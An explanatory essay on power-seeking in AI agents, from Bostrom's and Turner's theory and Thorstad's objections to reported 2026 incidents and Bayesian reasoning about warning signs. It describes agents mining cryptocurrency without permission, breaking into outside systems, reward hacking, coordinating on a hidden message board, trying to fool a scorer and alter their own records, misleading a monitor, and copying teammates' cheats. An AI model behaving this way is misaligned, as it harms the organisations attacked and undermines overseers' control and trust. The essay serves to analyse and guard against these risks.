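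The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the standard version of the idea in 2012. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because these raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. A common example, from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, is an agent that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Critics replied that such stories project human ambition onto machines.

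In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a proof that did not depend on any human motive. They described the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

In a simple invented example, an agent can switch itself off for good, or stay on and then settle permanently in state A, B or C. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states, including "off". Switching off is optimal in the six where "off" gets the 4, and staying on is optimal in the other 18, or 75%.

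Staying on wins more often because it leaves more options. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the reward an agent could secure on average across many reward functions. If the reward for each final state is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of n available states is worth on average

n / (n + 1)

An agent that is already off has only one state available and a power of 0.5, while an agent that can still choose among A, B and C has a power of 0.75.

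The theorem applies to any environment with a certain symmetry. Roughly, the options left open by one action must include a copy of those left open by the other. For any reward function, at least half the ways of reassigning its values among the states then favour the action that leaves more options. This symmetry often arises when an agent can be shut down. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the minimum share from one half to three quarters for one of the original examples. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for the video-game character Pac-Man to die immediately.

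This answers the charge of projecting human motives, but it is far from enough to support conclusions about real agents. The original theorem is about optimal policies, which training rarely produces, though Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. The theorem also treats reward functions as equally likely, whereas developers choose theirs. A developer who rewards an agent for shutting down on request has chosen one of the minority of reward functions that do not favour power-seeking. Power-seeking in this sense also includes harmless behaviour, such as keeping Pac-Man alive. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

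Thorstad objects that a means can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Predictions of catastrophe require the stronger claim that agents will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control, and Thorstad finds no argument or theorem that establishes this.

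Thorstad also thinks language models are less prone to such mistakes than the simple agents in the standard examples. When asked whether it would give every living person a tumour to speed up cancer research, GPT-4o said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This answer is weak evidence about how agents behave, because answering a hypothetical question is very different from spending hours on a task that keeps failing.

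### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

A team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba seemed to have found an example of resource acquisition, one of Omohundro's drives. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's report on an agent called ROME, an agent in training used the team's computers to mine cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine, without being prompted to do either.

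The team learned of this when a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred in several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

The team describes the behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected it with convergent instrumental goals. The evidence supports that reading only weakly. The team's report includes no transcript of the mining or account of the agent's reasons, and it states that the tasks did not require the behaviour. If the cryptocurrency was of no use for the task, instrumental convergence explains the mining only if the agent had some other goal that money would serve. A later statement attributed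 to Alibaba gave a more ordinary explanation: the agent was assigned to investigate unusual processor use on a server, and decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner so that there would be a suspicious process to study. The statement also said that nothing outside the sandbox was affected, which is hard to reconcile with the report's account of a connection to an outside machine.

It is not certain that the agent was ROME. The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning but reports it in a section on preparing training data, which also involved other models. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to questions. The case is good evidence that an agent can do something costly that nobody requested, but we can learn little from it about why that happens.

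### What drove OpenAI's agents

Much more is known about the causes in OpenAI's case. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, its agents used a store of software packages as a message board and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI, the AI platform Hugging Face and others. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and identifies four patterns behind it: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

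The reward hacking had begun in training. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without access to the original, but obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the page had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

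Nobody intended to reward these means, but each reward made similar behaviour more likely. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents tried to probe the surrounding system increasingly often. These attempts were especially common when the tools an agent was supposed to use were missing or broken, which is hard to prevent entirely in training on this scale. OpenAI adds that developers sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut, so it is difficult to decide what to penalise. Its conclusion that this reinforcement may have contributed to the July events is plausible, but nobody has trained a comparison model without those rewards.

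The agents' persistence left a clearer trace. The test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. The effects of task difficulty and reasoning time are hard to separate, because an agent that solves its task quickly has no reason to look for other methods. Either way, most of the unplanned tool use came from agents whose original plan had failed.

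The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked and how to fool it, according to METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that investigated part of the incident at OpenAI's request. The organisations told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any task. But the agents anticipated that the scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating. They also tried to alter the records of their own actions.

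The fear was mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had reached its answer. The effort therefore could not have improved any score. An agent that reasons about its scorer can evidently do harm even when the harm does not increase its reward, which makes its behaviour harder to predict from the reward alone.

OpenAI traces the unauthorised communication to training in which agents worked together through an official tool. It thinks the habit of communicating carried over to settings where that tool was unavailable. Typically, one agent left a note for its own later use, and others found it and realised they could reply. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

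On the message board, some agents dropped their own tasks and began gathering access and information that might help the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". This is the best evidence of instrumental convergence in any of the 2026 cases, because agents with different tasks sought the same general-purpose means. But all the tasks came from one hacking test, so the agents' goals varied much less than the goals Bostrom had in mind.

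The agents' reasoning also bears on Thorstad's point about moral understanding. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its instructions and paused, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". So a model can state the correct objection to an action and still take it. Other agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part. According to METR and Redwood, about 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the board joined in. The damage was far short of the permanent loss of human control that Thorstad discusses.

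An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May, and a security alert led staff to it again on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The staff on call decided that the tests did not need to stop. In this case, unplanned tool use came about six weeks before harm. We cannot tell from one such case how often similar signs are not followed by harm, since companies have little reason to publish reports about those.

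### Faulty tests or faulty agents?

A rival explanation is that people set these agents up to misbehave. The agents were told to break into computers, and some of their tasks may have been impossible. The usual safeguards were off, and the barriers around the tests had holes. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, called OpenAI's breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story".

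Anthropic at first explained its own cases in much the same way. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. The models kept working on the assigned exercise, and Anthropic saw no evidence of one "pursuing a goal of its own". It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend).

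The events were also rare, involving only six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, though the rate among runs with a working connection may have been much higher. OpenAI attributes its incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". In preliminary experiments, giving its model the instructions and software that customers use cut the tendency to break into surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. If the set-up can change behaviour that much, a test without it is a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

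The best reply comes from Anthropic, which later withdrew part of its own explanation. A longer investigation by Anthropic found a fourth intrusion and two recurring faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm in order to finish a task. The investigators restarted the models from points partway through the original runs, sometimes after changing the evidence in front of them:

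| Model | In the original run | In the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept writing that it was in a simulation | Kept attacking when signs of the real internet were clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable |
| Internal research model | Decided it was in a copy of the internet, later realised its target was real and stopped | Usually kept attacking |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Attacked much less often after clues that it had no authorisation |

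If the false prompt had been the only cause, clearer evidence that it was false should have stopped Mythos 5 much sooner. Copies of the same model that saw the evidence without the rest of the run were also much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Being in the middle of the task seems to have distorted the model's judgement. The rival explanation fits Opus 4.7 better, since a clearer statement of what was allowed would probably have prevented much of the harm.

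The set-up therefore explains how the agents could reach real systems and partly explains why they attacked them, but it does not explain all of Mythos 5's behaviour. The fact that these were only tests is also little comfort, because the agents entered real organisations' systems. Developers also use powerful models internally for months before releasing them, often with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic's follow-up tests complicate the premise that more capable systems find more dangerous means. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The comparison is imperfect because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. But it suggests that training can reduce a model's tendency to use harmful means while its ability to find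 them stays the same or grows. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, though it could not identify a single cause of the problem.

Biased reasoning can also mislead the systems meant to catch it. When Anthropic ran a new monitor over the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too, and the monitor raised no alarm.

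### Cheating that spreads between agents

OpenAI's conclusion that agents adopted one another's goals comes from a single complicated incident. Vaid tested a similar influence under controlled conditions, in experiments on cheating in teams. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which only forbidden code could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Agents based on one OpenAI model cheated in 7% of cases when working alone and in 94% after seeing a cheat that had been accepted.

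Catching the cheats did not fully solve the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the shared record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 went on to cheat.

Objections from other agents worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and to 2 after two warnings. But in a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

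Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after those rounds.

The spread of cheating had limits. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. A new agent that took over with only its predecessor's notes cheated slightly more often if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat (39% of cases, against 32% otherwise). Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid also planted the first cheat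 in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with the same kind of fault.

The gap between 7% and 94% is a reason to distrust a test that finds few warning signs. A developer who tested this model only by itself would have seen little cheating and could have concluded that a team of such agents was safe.

### How much a warning is worth

A sign of danger is useful only if dangerous systems show it more often than safe ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of systems are dangerous, meaning that they would cause serious harm in ordinary use, and that 80% of dangerous systems show some sign in testing. How far the sign should raise our estimate depends on how many safe systems show it too. Among 2,000 systems, 100 would be dangerous and 1,900 safe:

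| | 40% of safe systems show the sign | 5% of safe systems show the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems with the sign | 80 | 80 |
| Safe systems with the sign | 760 | 95 |
| Chance that a system with the sign is dangerous | 80 / 840 ≈ 10% | 80 / 175 ≈ 46% |
| Chance that a system without the sign is dangerous | 20 / 1,160 ≈ 2% | 20 / 1,825 ≈ 1% |

The same sign raises the estimate from 5% to 10% in one case and to 46% in the other. The general rule uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

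odds after = odds before × (share of dangerous systems with the sign / share of safe systems with the sign)

Suppose 5% of AI systems are unsafe, and 80% of those show self-directed tool use. If 40% of safe systems also show it, a system that does has about a 10% chance of being unsafe. If only 5% of safe systems show it, that chance rises to about 46%.

Unplanned tool use by itself is probably closer to the 40% case, or weaker. Any capable agent with a command line will find uses for programs that nobody listed, and most of those uses are what its developers hoped for. A narrower sign should be stronger evidence, such as an agent writing that an action is unauthorised and then taking it, or continuing to attack as the evidence of real harm grows. Nobody has measured how common such signs are among safe systems, and doing so would require knowing which systems are safe.

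Test conditions matter for the same reason. Impossible tasks and missing safeguards probably lead many otherwise safe agents to break rules, so the sign is less informative under those conditions. The same behaviour on an ordinary task with the usual safeguards on would be much more alarming. Several agents showing the sign in one test may also be little more informative than one, because agents that share a message board or a faulty prompt do not act independently.

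Even a weak warning sign can justify a small precaution. If pausing a test would prevent the harm, the pause is worthwhile whenever the severity of the harm, multiplied by its probability, exceeds the loss from pausing. At a probability of 10%, the harm has to be only about ten times as bad as the pause, and a break-in at another company is far more than ten times as bad as delaying a research test by a few hours. By this reasoning, the staff who saw the alert on 27 June did not need to believe that a breach was likely to stop the tests. OpenAI has since changed its rules and now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
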